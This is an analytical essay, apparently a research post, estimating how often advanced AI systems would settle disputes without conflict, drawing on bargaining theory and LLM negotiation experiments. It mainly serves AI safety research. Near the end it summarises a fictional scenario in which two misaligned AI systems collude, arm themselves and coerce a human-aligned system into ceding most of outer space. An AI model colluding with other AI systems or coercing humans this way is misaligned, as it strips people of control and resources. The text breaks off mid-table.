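
A higher floor matters only if bargaining sometimes fails, and it isn't obvious why capable AI systems would let it fail when there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to a fight. Fearon thought that an explanation of war has to show what stopped the two sides from agreeing beforehand and avoiding the losses of fighting. It isn't enough to say that a state went to war because it expected to gain more than it lost.

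Fearon found three possible causes of failure to agree: private information the parties have reason to misrepresent, promises they can't trust each other to keep, and goods they can't divide. The baseline settlement rate, b, depends on how often these causes arise between AI systems and how often the systems commit themselves to incompatible demands, which greater intelligence may not prevent.

### Private information

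Suppose A would win a conflict with probability 0.7 and would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A doesn't know how much B would lose by fighting. If B would lose 0.1, it expects 0.2 from a conflict and will refuse any smaller share. If B would lose 0.25, it will accept as little as 0.05.

If A can make only one offer, demanding 0.8 is safe because B accepts either way. Demanding 0.95 works only if B's costs are high, and otherwise leads to a war worth 0.6 to A. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B's costs are high, the larger demand is worth:

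0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.81

So A runs a 40 per cent risk of war for an average gain of 0.01. B can't prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say the same if they were high. To be believed, B may have to do something a bluffer wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilising troops, which can itself start a war.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 per cent if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims. Japan might have been more convincing if it had explained its war plan, but that would have made the plan less likely to work.

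AI systems may have better options. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that they could make copies of themselves for others to inspect. In the example, if B's costs are low, it has nothing to lose from an inspection. If B refuses, A can infer that B's costs are high and safely demand 0.95, so they avoid war whether or not B allows the inspection.

An inspection might also reveal a weakness that the other side could exploit, as with the Japanese war plan. The two systems could then let their copies inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can make disclosure conditional in this way. According to Clifton, such agents always have an efficient equilibrium. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a combination of strategies in which no agent could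 do better by changing only its own strategy.

B would still have to prove that the copy is genuine. For something as complex as a whole civilisation, running simulations that need a lot of computing power may be the only way to find out how willing it is to fight. Bargaining between AI systems and humans looks harder still. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* predicts information failures between them because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't easily interpret AI systems, and the two sides analyse information differently.

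### Promises that nobody can enforce

Now suppose A and B know everything about each other, but the balance of power is about to shift. A's chance of winning a war is 0.7 this year and will be 0.3 next year, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A can expect 0.6 from fighting now. If A waits, B will expect 0.6 from fighting, so A will get at most 0.4.

B could promise A 0.65 permanently. Both would prefer this to an immediate war, and B would keep 0.35 instead of the 0.2 it expects from fighting. But next year B would gain by breaking the promise, so A attacks now.

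A large first-strike advantage has a similar effect. If whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.7, each side expects 0.6 from a surprise attack, and no division can give both that much. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot them in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because the victim won't survive to retaliate.

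Advanced AI could make problems of private information and commitment worse, since a system's power might increase suddenly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligent AI, and treats commitment problems as the greater danger.

But AI systems may be able to make promises that humans can't. Clifton mentions a "value handshake", in which two systems jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the example, the successor could guarantee A its 0.65 no matter how strong B became.

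AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or design a trustworthy successor. Even if a system knows how to build a more transparent successor, doing so could take so long that a rival gets ahead. Partial progress toward transparency could also do harm, because agents whose threats are more credible may make more threats and end up carrying out more of them.

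### Goods that the parties can't divide

Fearon finds indivisible issues the least convincing cause of bargaining failure. The Franco-Prussian war was immediately about which prince would take the Spanish throne. In principle the two candidates could have taken turns, although nobody at home would have tolerated it. Parties can also compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

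Computing power is easy to divide. Two AI systems could also build a single powerful successor that gives some weight to the aims of each, even though control over it may seem indivisible.

AI systems could also hold a lottery for a good that can't be divided. Clifton points out that the loser of a lottery over, say, a holy site has no reason to give it up unless something binds the loser to the result. So if AI systems can make binding promises, they should usually be able to agree on how to allocate indivisible goods too.

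### How Alice and Bob reach incompatible demands

DiGiovanni's June 2026 model of AI bargaining removes most of these obstacles, but its two agents, Alice and Bob, can still fail to agree. The model assumes that they have no private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and that all their commitments are fully credible.

The model has two phases. In the first, each agent can commit to limits on how it will bargain, such as never accepting less than 50 per cent. It can also open or close channels for learning about the other agent's commitments. This phase ends once each agent knows which program the other has committed to use. In the second phase, the programs exchange demands.

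DiGiovanni gives a simple example of a program for Alice. If it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, it demands everything. Otherwise it accepts no less than 50 per cent and fights if they disagree. The result depends on the program Bob has chosen:

| Bob's program | Alice's demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts whatever Alice leaves | 100% | Alice takes everything |
| Insists on 50% | 50% | They divide the resource equally |
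| Insists on 70% | 50% | The demands add up to 120%, and they fight |

Bob might insist on 70 per cent because he expects Alice to settle for 30. If he could read her program before choosing his own, he would see that she won't accept that. Explaining why they fail to agree therefore requires explaining why he doesn't read her program first.

In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, a follow-up to the model, DiGiovanni answers that looking may get Bob a worse deal. Alice can guess that Bob would look only to adjust to her demands, so she has a reason to write a program that demands more if he has looked.

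Suppose the whole resource is worth 100 and a fight is worth 20 to each agent. Bob believes that if he looks, Alice's program will demand 70, which leaves him 30. If he doesn't look and insists on 50, he gets 50 if her program accepts an equal division and a fight if it doesn't. Let *r* be the probability that it accepts. Not looking is better for Bob if:

50*r* + 20(1 − *r*) > 30

This is true if *r* is above one third. If *r* is 0.6, Bob expects 38 from not looking, so he accepts a 40 per cent risk of a fight that he could avoid by reading a file.

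Bob could instead commit, without looking, to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. Alice then has a reason to write a program that detects such programs and demands more from them.

DiGiovanni doubts that Alice and Bob can rely on similar reasoning to reach agreement. If they reasoned similarly enough, each could treat its own choice as evidence of the other's, demand half and expect the other to do the same. But two agents can follow the same theory of rational choice and still differ in how they model the situation, what evidence they notice and what shortcuts they take. DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that there will be several groups of rational agents, and that similarity will let agents predict only members of their own group.

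Much of game theory avoids this problem by assuming that rational agents will reach an equilibrium. If Bob demands 70, Alice's best response is to demand 30, and the two demands are compatible. DiGiovanni drops this assumption because it requires each agent to be right about what the other will do.

Alice can know Bob's whole history and still not know how to extrapolate from it. His past behaviour may come from situations with much lower stakes, or with courts to settle disputes, and he may have changed his strategy since. This weakens the usual defence of assuming equilibrium play, which is that agents can learn to predict each other from experience. Humans don't reliably play equilibrium strategies either, even in games much simpler than this one.

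In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

How much risk Bob will accept also depends on how bad a fight would be. If a fight were worth −50 to him instead of 20, he would refuse to look only if *r* were above 0.8. At *r* = 0.6 he would look, and there would be no fight. So the inputs of the two-outcome model may not be independent, because a worse U_¬B can make agents more careful and raise b. The effect could be weaker if Alice knows how much Bob fears a fight and therefore demands more.

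### Disagreement about what is fair

Agents may also fail to agree when both are trying to be fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this normative disagreement. They consider developers who train AI systems separately, each with a reasonable standard of fairness, and deploy them without first agreeing on one.

In one of their games, two agents choose between Bach and Stravinsky and get nothing unless they choose the same composer:

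| | Second chooses Bach | Second chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First chooses Bach | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| First chooses Stravinsky | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

A utilitarian favours Bach because it gives the highest total payoff, while an egalitarian favours Stravinsky because it gives the worse-off agent the most. A shared coin toss between the two is the Nash solution, because its expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have the largest product.

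The two agents can fail to agree here even if neither is greedy. If the first is egalitarian and the second is utilitarian, each chooses the composer that is better for the other, and both get nothing.

The problem is smaller if the agents are in equivalent positions. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, a fair coin toss would satisfy every impartial standard. Impartiality also rules out some demands in unequal games. For example, an agent could not use any impartial standard to justify demanding payoffs of 1 and 11 over 15 and 10.

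Stastny and colleagues trained small AI agents on four games. Two, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are the repeated Bach and Stravinsky game and a game in which a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a grid.

In the coin game, the agents must step on "cooperation coins" together to collect them, and one agent benefits more than the other. Each agent can also collect "disagreement coins" of its own colour by itself. Always collecting the cooperation coins together gives the highest total payoff, but under a standard that penalises inequality, the disadvantaged agent may also take some disagreement coins.

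The researchers compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained separately. They scored each result from 0 (a complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best possible result by at least one of the standards). In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually still cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they had the same standard and much worse if their standards differed.

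In the coin game, agents sometimes mistook moves that followed a different standard of fairness for cheating, and punished them. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, but the score was 0.12 when the first agent was utilitarian and the second penalised inequality.

The researchers then built agents that accept more than one standard. Such an agent first checks whether its partner is following a different standard. If so, it picks again from the standards it accepts. It punishes only behaviour that none of them would justify. A utilitarian agent paired with one of these flexible agents scored 0.69.

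But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If an agent accepts two standards and its partner accepts only one, they will use the partner's. Developers therefore have a reason to build agents that accept only the standard that favours them, just as Bob has a reason not to adjust to Alice.

The experiments show that good intentions and the ability to cooperate aren't enough to ensure agreement, but they don't establish what b will be for advanced systems. The agents were small neural networks that knew each other's rewards and couldn't discuss their disagreement. More capable systems could at least ask each other what they think is fair, though they would still have to choose between the answers.

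### Spite and refusal to forgive

So far, both sides have wanted to avoid conflict. Clifton also considers agents that don't. A purely spiteful agent tries to make another agent's outcome as bad as possible. An unforgiving agent would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it prefers.

Clifton thinks these extremes are unlikely, but a milder form of spite also makes agreement harder. Suppose again that A would win a war with probability 0.7 and that fighting costs each side 0.1, but that each side now counts some fraction of the other's gains as a loss to itself:

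| Weight on the other's gains | Settlements that both accept (A's share) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.70 only |

The range of settlements shrinks because each side takes some satisfaction in the other's losses from war. At a weight of 1, only one settlement remains, and it is no better for either side than fighting.

Training could produce spite by accident. Suppose an agent can give up one point to make its opponent lose three. This lowers its own score, but it gains two points relative to its opponent. A training process that keeps whichever agent beats its opponent will therefore favour the agent that does this. Evolutionary biologists have proposed similar explanations for spite in nature. Training on human data might also give AI systems vengeful habits that the people concerned wouldn't endorse on reflection.

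Developers may be able to prevent some spite by removing training environments that reward harming others. Making AI systems more intelligent wouldn't help, because a spiteful agent isn't mistaken about how to get what it wants.

### The case for a high settlement rate

The best argument for a high b is that AI systems could remove the main causes of war between humans. They could verify each other's strength, build institutions that enforce their agreements, and compare huge numbers of possible deals with little effort. They have more to gain from using these abilities when a conflict would destroy more.

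AI systems could also prepare for incompatible demands. Clifton suggests that agents make a series of conditional commitments, so that if the first ones clash, they try a second bargaining procedure, and if that fails, a third. Developers could help by giving their systems the same standard of fairness before deployment. In experiments by Stastny and colleagues, separately trained agents that shared a standard lost only a little.

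Reputation might also help. DiGiovanni's model leaves it out because only two agents interact at a time. An agent that has to deal with many others could lose a lot of business if it became known for starting fights. But Fearon notes that a small nation may fight a war it expects to lose to deter others from attacking it. An AI system might likewise gain from being known never to give in.

### Why intelligence may not be enough

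Intelligence helps an agent find efficient settlements, but there are usually many of these, and the parties prefer different ones. It also helps one agent predict another, but it helps the other anticipate those predictions and exploit them. Macé and colleagues add that there may be no single rational way to act, since even extremely capable agents can start from different assumptions. If AI systems can read each other's code, aggressive commitments also become more credible and therefore more tempting.

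People who expect b to be close to 1 therefore need both evidence that AI systems will be able to make binding agreements and a reason to think the systems won't lock in high demands before making one. Shared training or similar ways of reasoning might provide that reason for some pairs of systems, but probably not for all.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose private information prevents a settlement in 10 per cent of disputes, untrustworthy promises in 15 per cent and incompatible commitments in another 15 per cent. These figures are invented. If the three causes are independent:

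b = 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.65

If better technology eliminated the first two causes, b would rise to 0.85. But if it also made agents more willing to commit to high demands, so that incompatible commitments blocked 35 per cent of settlements, b would return to 0.65.

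## How often do present AI agents reach agreement?

The percentages in that calculation were invented, but researchers have measured settlement rates by having AI agents negotiate with each other. Most of the agents are language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. The researchers give each agent written instructions, called a prompt, that specify its goals.

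Current language models nearly always reach a deal when one is possible and the only consequence of failure is getting nothing. Li and colleagues found an agreement rate of 96.2 per cent, and their agents needed about six turns on average. In the simulated markets that Liu and colleagues built, between 0.6 and 8.2 per cent of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model.

### High agreement with poor joint gains

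Liu and colleagues gave five models 160 tasks, with the same model playing buyers and sellers. The two sides had up to 20 rounds to propose identical contracts, and a deal was valid only if neither side lost by it. The overall score rewards deals that are quick, efficient and evenly balanced:

| Model | Ran out of time | Overall score (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 42.3 |
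| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7% | 25.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 22.9 |

Qwen ran out of time less often than Claude but scored almost 10 points lower, so ranking the models by how often they reach a deal would wrongly place Qwen above Claude.

Gemini's deals realised, on average, 67 per cent of the largest total gain that buyer and seller could have made together, and InternVL3's realised 57 per cent. If b is the average position of outcomes on a scale from no deal (0) to the best possible deal (1), it is about 0.67 for Gemini. Measuring b by the share of negotiations that finished in time would instead give 0.99.

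Efficient deals can still be one-sided. Claude's contracts came close to the largest possible total gain more often than any other model's, 21.2 per cent of the time, but many of them gave one side most of it. No model produced deals that were both efficient and reasonably balanced more than 8.9 per cent of the time.

The scoring penalizes failure only slightly and favors agreement. A negotiation that runs for all 20 rounds without a deal scores about −2.6, while any valid deal in the first round scores at least 20, even if one side gains nothing from it.

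### Why agents miss better deals

Li and colleagues tested how well their agents understood each other by giving an agent the transcript after a negotiation and asking what its partner had wanted. The agent named its partner's top priority correctly 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess among the five issues. Its estimate of the lowest score the partner would accept was off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100. An agent that relied on such an estimate would often misjudge whether a deal was possible.

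The agents also tended to assume that others shared their priorities. In another test, the researchers gave priorities to a model that had not taken part and asked it to identify a negotiator's top priority from a transcript. The model was right 66.6 per cent of the time when its priorities matched the negotiator's, but 51.6 per cent of the time when they were opposite, even though the transcript was the same.

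These errors are factual, so better models might make fewer of them. Fewer errors would raise the value of each settlement but might not make settlements more common.

### People, language models and Bayesian agents in one game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models and a set of Bayesian agents in the same trading game. A Bayesian agent starts with probabilities for what the other players might want and revises them as it sees how they respond.

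Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, the first can trade it to the second for a green chip and gain $0.30, while the second gains $0.40.

The players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and each makes three offers. The other two decide separately whether to accept, and if both do, the game picks one of them at random. If an offer fails, everyone keeps their chips and the next player takes a turn. The human players could keep their gains as a bonus.

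The researchers calculated the largest total gain possible if no player ends up worse off than at the start. The players realised these shares of it:

| Players | 2 colours | 3 colours | 4 colours | Proposer's average gain from an accepted trade (3 colours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 |
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 |
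| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 |

The differences between GPT-4o and the people were small enough to be due to chance, but the two traded very differently. People usually offered about one chip for each chip they asked for. In its accepted trades, GPT-4o gave about 1.8 chips for each one it received, and other copies of GPT-4o readily agreed. It often gave away chips early that it could have traded on better terms later. Qian and colleagues also had the models draft several offers and choose the best, but this made little difference.

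The Bayesian agents achieved the highest total gain, even though they asked for more than they gave and the other players often refused. Each agent made the offer with the highest expected gain, given the chance that another player would accept. If both other players refused, everyone could rule out any private values at which those two would have accepted. A refused offer used up one of the nine turns but helped the players find better trades later.

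So the share of offers that agents accept is an even worse stand-in for b than the share of negotiations that end in a deal, and it would make the Bayesian agents look like the worst bargainers in the study.

The Bayesian agents had an advantage because Qian and colleagues wrote them for this game. The agents knew how the private values were drawn, and they correctly assumed that their opponents would accept any profitable trade, whereas people might refuse the same offers as unfair. Each group played only against its own kind, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a Bayesian agent met GPT-4o. Qian and colleagues do warn that a tougher opponent could exploit a model that concedes so easily.

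Even perfect bargainers could not count on a 100 per cent agreement rate, because when valuations are private, no bargaining procedure can guarantee an efficient result and also give everyone a reason to be honest.

### A market for real belongings

Most experiments use imaginary goods, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which copies of Claude, the company's language model, traded real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then wrote advertisements, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone.

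The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Owners kept the items that didn't sell. Nobody may have wanted those items at a price the owner would accept, so the lack of a deal doesn't necessarily mean that bargaining failed. Some deals probably created little value, such as one in which an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

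Anthropic ran three other versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference, giving Opus's deals an average fairness rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7.

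If future agents bargain for people, users' satisfaction may be poor evidence that the agents bargained well. The possible joint gain is also hard to measure with real goods, because nobody has a complete list of what each person would pay for each item.

### Do friendly instructions help?

Far more data comes from a tournament reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). For the tournament, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and played about 120,000 negotiations over a chair's price, a tenancy and a job offer. They were told they could walk away.

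Agents with warmer prompts, which emphasised friendliness and empathy, reached more deals. In the tenancy and job negotiations, they also earned more for themselves and created more joint value on average, mainly because fewer of their negotiations failed. In negotiations that ended in a deal, the warm agents earned less than the cold ones and had no significant advantage in joint value.

Agreement rates affect expected utility, so a warm agent that gets slightly worse terms can still do better on average than colder agents that often fail to reach a deal.

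Anthropic found less effect from instructions. Sellers who asked their agents to be aggressive were no more or less likely to sell, and they didn't get significantly higher prices once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive agents didn't pay less either. Anthropic's market was much smaller than the tournament, perhaps too small to detect such effects. It also used more capable models, whose usual way of bargaining may be harder to change with a sentence or two.

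### Who gets the gains?

In a negotiation about price alone, every deal that both sides prefer to no deal is Pareto-efficient, because changing the price only moves money from one side to the other. In this case, the agreement rate measures the share of joint gains realised. But a modeller who shares one side's values also needs to know how much that side gets.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in 1,800 price negotiations each, against a program whose hidden limits the researchers knew. The strongest models nearly always reached a deal if one was possible, but they differed in how much of the gain they kept. Because failing to agree was worth zero to both sides, an agent's average share of the available gain is its agreement rate multiplied by its average share when it agrees. For example, an agent that settles 98 per cent of the time and keeps 30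 per cent of the gain when it does averages 29 per cent, while one that settles 80 per cent of the time and keeps 60 per cent averages 48 per cent.

Some agents are much easier to exploit than others. In the 2025 workshop paper *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine versions of language models divide sets of items that the parties valued differently. They treated the choice of agent as a game itself and looked for its equilibria. They measured total gains, whether either party would have preferred the other's share, and how much a party could gain by switching to another agent. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o best combined high total gains with fairness and were the hardest to exploit. The Gemini and Claude models were consistently weak against a rigid strategy called Tough.

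*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, presented in 2026, covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games in which up to ten agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. Joint gains rose with capability, but stronger agents also took more from weaker ones. Within the range of models tested, play shifted from fair to exploitative as capability rose. Differences in capability mattered less in the treaty game than in the other two, and giving models more time to reason did not reliably improve their results.

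If the system that shares the modeller's values is the weaker one, making the other system more capable could increase the total gain but still leave the modeller worse off.

### When is no deal a failure?

Sometimes no deal is the right result. In some of Zhang and colleagues' negotiations, the buyer's highest price was below the seller's lowest, so any agreement was a mistake by at least one side. If 20 of 100 negotiations are like this and the agents settle the other 80, their agreement rate is 80 per cent even though they made no errors. Anyone estimating b from such data should leave out the negotiations in which no price was acceptable to both sides.

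*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) gives a buyer or seller a score of zero for reaching no deal and minus infinity for agreeing to a price beyond its own limit. This makes sense for an agent that handles somebody's money. In a dispute that could end in war, however, failing to agree would carry the larger penalty, since even a very poor settlement may be better than fighting.

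Delay can also reduce the gain from a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, therefore measures efficiency with and without a cost for each round. Its benchmark is a model in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever both can gain. If each round of delay reduced a deal's remaining value by 5 per cent, a deal in the sixth round would be worth 77 per cent of the same deal in the first.

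### What the results can tell us about future systems

The experiments are good evidence that present agents can settle simple commercial disputes, but have more trouble reaching a good deal than reaching any deal at all. Better models will probably waste less. Estimating b for powerful systems with conflicting goals is much harder, and even small changes in the setting can affect the results.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament of nine kinds of negotiating software. One agent had learned by trial and error in isolated negotiations. The share of its negotiations that led to a match collapsed when rival agents competed with it for scarce customers. A version trained against rivals avoided this problem but failed because the data it received in the tournament didn't match its training data. Tests in which two agents negotiate alone would not have revealed either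 weakness.

The same problem was milder in the market tasks, where the average score of Liu and colleagues' five models fell from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 with more participants. *PieArena* (2026), which uses negotiation exercises from business schools, points out that the task gets harder as the other side gets stronger. A model's agreement rate therefore depends on the other agents and the setting, and it may be very different when either changes.

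The low stakes in these games could bias the estimate in either direction. Agents that fail to agree usually only miss a gain, so they can hold out for more without risking disaster. They might settle more often if they feared a war, but a larger prize might also make it worth locking in a high demand. The results provide no evidence about U_¬B, because the agents don't go on to fight when they fail to agree.

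An agent's readiness to concede may also come from its training rather than from the goal in its prompt. Qian and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid friction because developers train them on cooperative conversations. An AI system that acquired its own goal during training might be much less willing to concede than GPT-4o is when it bargains over coloured chips.

Many studies also pair a model with copies of itself. All the agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament ran on the same model, and so did both sides in Liu and colleagues' markets. Copies are likely to share habits and ideas about what is reasonable, which should make agreement easier. The earlier experiments with separately trained agents suggest that systems from different developers may lack this advantage. Li and colleagues paired two families of models and still found a high agreement rate, but both families were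 language models with broadly similar training.

Few of the games permit threats or binding commitments. Liu and colleagues tried one hostile tactic, in which a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added an extreme condition, such as a 100-year right to a refund. GPT-5.4 and Qwen consistently refused. This shows some resistance to trickery, but the buyer could not harm a seller who refused.

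Of the three causes of failure in the calculation of b, these experiments mostly test private information. The rules usually carry out every deal, so agents have little reason to doubt each other's promises. They can also keep revising their offers until time runs out, so incompatible demands seldom become permanent. Suppose we took the 96.2 per cent agreement rate at face value and used it to replace only the invented figure for private information. The estimate of b would rise from 0.65 to just 0.70:

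b = 0.962 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.70

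## What happens when there are many bargains at once?

Two agents with a 95 per cent chance of settling will usually settle. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if each pair has that same chance, about two of the 45 bargains fail on average. How bad that is depends on how much damage two failures can do.

In the running example, complete success is worth 100 and complete failure −50. If value depends on the share of pairs that settle, then:

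U = 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−50) = 92.5

But suppose one failure spoils everything, for instance because a war between any two agents would destroy what the others have built. The future is then worth 100 only if all 45 pairs settle. If failures are independent, the probability of that is 0.95^45, or about 10 per cent, and:

U = 0.099 × 100 + 0.901 × (−50) ≈ −35

The agents bargain equally well in both calculations, and only the reading of b, as a share or as a probability, is different.

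If one failure spoils everything, adding agents quickly makes things worse, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents:

| Agents | Pairs | Chance that every pair settles | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 92.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 86% | 79 |
| 5 | 10 | 60% | 40 |
| 7 | 21 | 34% | 1 |
| 8 | 28 | 24% | −14 |
| 10 | 45 | 10% | −35 |

With ten agents, each pair would have to settle about 97.6 per cent of the time for U to reach zero, and 99.9 per cent of the time for U to return to 92.5.

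Many real cases probably lie between the two rules. U is just above zero if the world can absorb only one failure without harm, 41 if it can absorb two, and 72 if it can absorb three. The share of settlements is a reasonable guide to value for commercial disputes like those in most experiments, but the one-failure rule is closer to the truth for wars with weapons that could kill everyone.

### When failures have a common cause

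Failures may not be independent. Suppose nine of the ten agents always settle with each other. The tenth has a one-in-four chance of being too aggressive to settle with anyone, and otherwise it settles with everyone. The average pair still settles 95 per cent of the time, but either all nine of the tenth agent's bargains fail or none do. The chance of no failure is 75 per cent, so U is 62.5 even if one failure ruins the whole outcome.

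Shared technology could have a similar effect. All ten agents might use the same software to verify promises, with a 4 per cent chance that a flaw in it makes every bargain fail. The average stays at 95 per cent if each pair otherwise fails about 1 per cent of the time. The probability that all 45 pairs settle is then about 60 per cent, and U is 40.

Failures can also be more spread out than they would be by chance, because one settlement may cause another bargain to fail. Suppose any two of three equally strong agents can shut out the third and divide 100 units between them. If A and B agree on 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer C 50, and so on. Whichever pair settles, the third agent has no deal. If something like this made two or three of the 45 bargains fail every time, the average pair could still settle 95 per cent of the time, but the 45 would never all settle,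 and U would be −50.

Under the one-failure rule, a pairwise settlement rate of 95 per cent is compatible with any U from −50 to 92.5. If value depends instead on the share of bargains that settle, correlation affects how much the outcome varies but not its expected utility. Tests of two agents at a time can't reveal these correlations. Researchers would have to run many agents together and record which failures coincide.

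### Large and small agents

Counting every pair equally makes little sense if some agents are much more powerful than others. Suppose two of the ten agents each hold 40 per cent of all resources, and the other eight each hold 2.5 per cent. One simple approach is to weight each pair by the product of its members' resources. The bargain between the two large agents then has 47 per cent of the total weight, while the 28 bargains among small agents together have 5 per cent.

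If every pair settles 95 per cent of the time, the weights don't affect the expected share. But suppose the two large agents settle with each other only 60 per cent of the time, and every other pair still settles 95 per cent of the time. Counting pairs equally then gives a settlement rate of 94 per cent and a U of 91, while weighting them by resources gives 78 per cent and 68.

However, an agent's resources can be a poor guide to how much harm it could do. A small agent with a biological weapon might deserve a much larger weight than its share of computing power.

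### Dealing mostly with similar agents

Soto points out that agents may deal mostly with others like themselves. Suppose agents with the modeller's values hold 10 per cent of all resources. They settle 90 per cent of their bargains with each other and 50 per cent of those with anyone else. If agents meet at random, a tenth of the group's bargains are internal, so its settlement rate is 54 per cent and U is 31. If half its bargains are internal, the rate is 70 per cent and U is 55, even though the agents are no better at bargaining.

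Soto suggests two reasons why this might happen. Agents with similar values may have similar internal designs, which would help them communicate. He expects this effect to be weak if almost any kind of mind can have almost any goal. Agents might also prefer cooperating with others who share their values. But then they might value the cooperation itself, which the model doesn't allow for.

Dealing mostly with similar agents isn't always an advantage, because it makes clashes with outsiders less likely but also leaves fewer chances to trade with them.

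### The size of a group with shared values

The number of agents that share the modeller's values could also affect how well the other agents bargain. Soto suggests that bargaining might become more stable if this group grew from 50 to 95 per cent of all agents, because there would be less chaos and fewer complicated deals to work out.

Suppose there are 100 equally powerful agents, and some belong to a group whose members never fight each other. If the group has 50 members, 3,725 of the 4,950 pairs of agents include at least one outsider, compared with only 485 if it has 95 members. If each of these pairs settles 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that no bargain fails is 2 per cent with 50 members and 62 per cent with 95.

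Growth from 0 to 1 per cent might have the opposite effect, since it introduces a new party with its own aims. If the other 99 agents all share one set of values, the newcomer creates 99 pairs that might clash where there were none before. But if all 100 already wanted different things, replacing one of them changes very little.

Soto isn't sure that the pattern holds near the extremes. A group with 95 per cent of all power might prefer to destroy the remaining agents rather than bargain with them. It might lose almost nothing by fighting, so in Fearon's model it would concede almost nothing. The settlement rate could therefore fall just as the group becomes safe.

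Counting agents only after they have fought all their wars would avoid these complications. Soto doubts that this would be a good approximation, because war and cooperation are too closely linked to happen one after the other.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, shows how bargains can overlap. Two AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend, one American and one Chinese, form something like a corporate merger. They build up enough weapons to threaten a war, though they would probably lose it. They then negotiate with a third system that represents the United States and its allies. The third system accepts a quarter of outer space and lets the other two have the rest, to avoid the deaths a war would cause.

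All three pairs in this story reach a settlement, but the settlement between the first two parties makes their threat against the third credible, and humans lose three quarters of space.

### Delegation games

Many AI agents will bargain for somebody else, so an agent may serve its client badly or fail to agree with other agents. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study both problems together in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each person (a "principal") leaves all decisions to one AI agent, and the agents then interact.

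In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the beach road 2, minus 2 or 3 if both cars take the same route. Even with congestion, the motorway is worth at least 3 to each car, so both take it. Their average utility would have been higher, at 4, if they had taken different routes. If one of the passengers wanted to see the sea, that passenger's car also took the wrong route for them.

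Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | An agent's preferences with its principal's | The preferences are identical (0 means opposite) |
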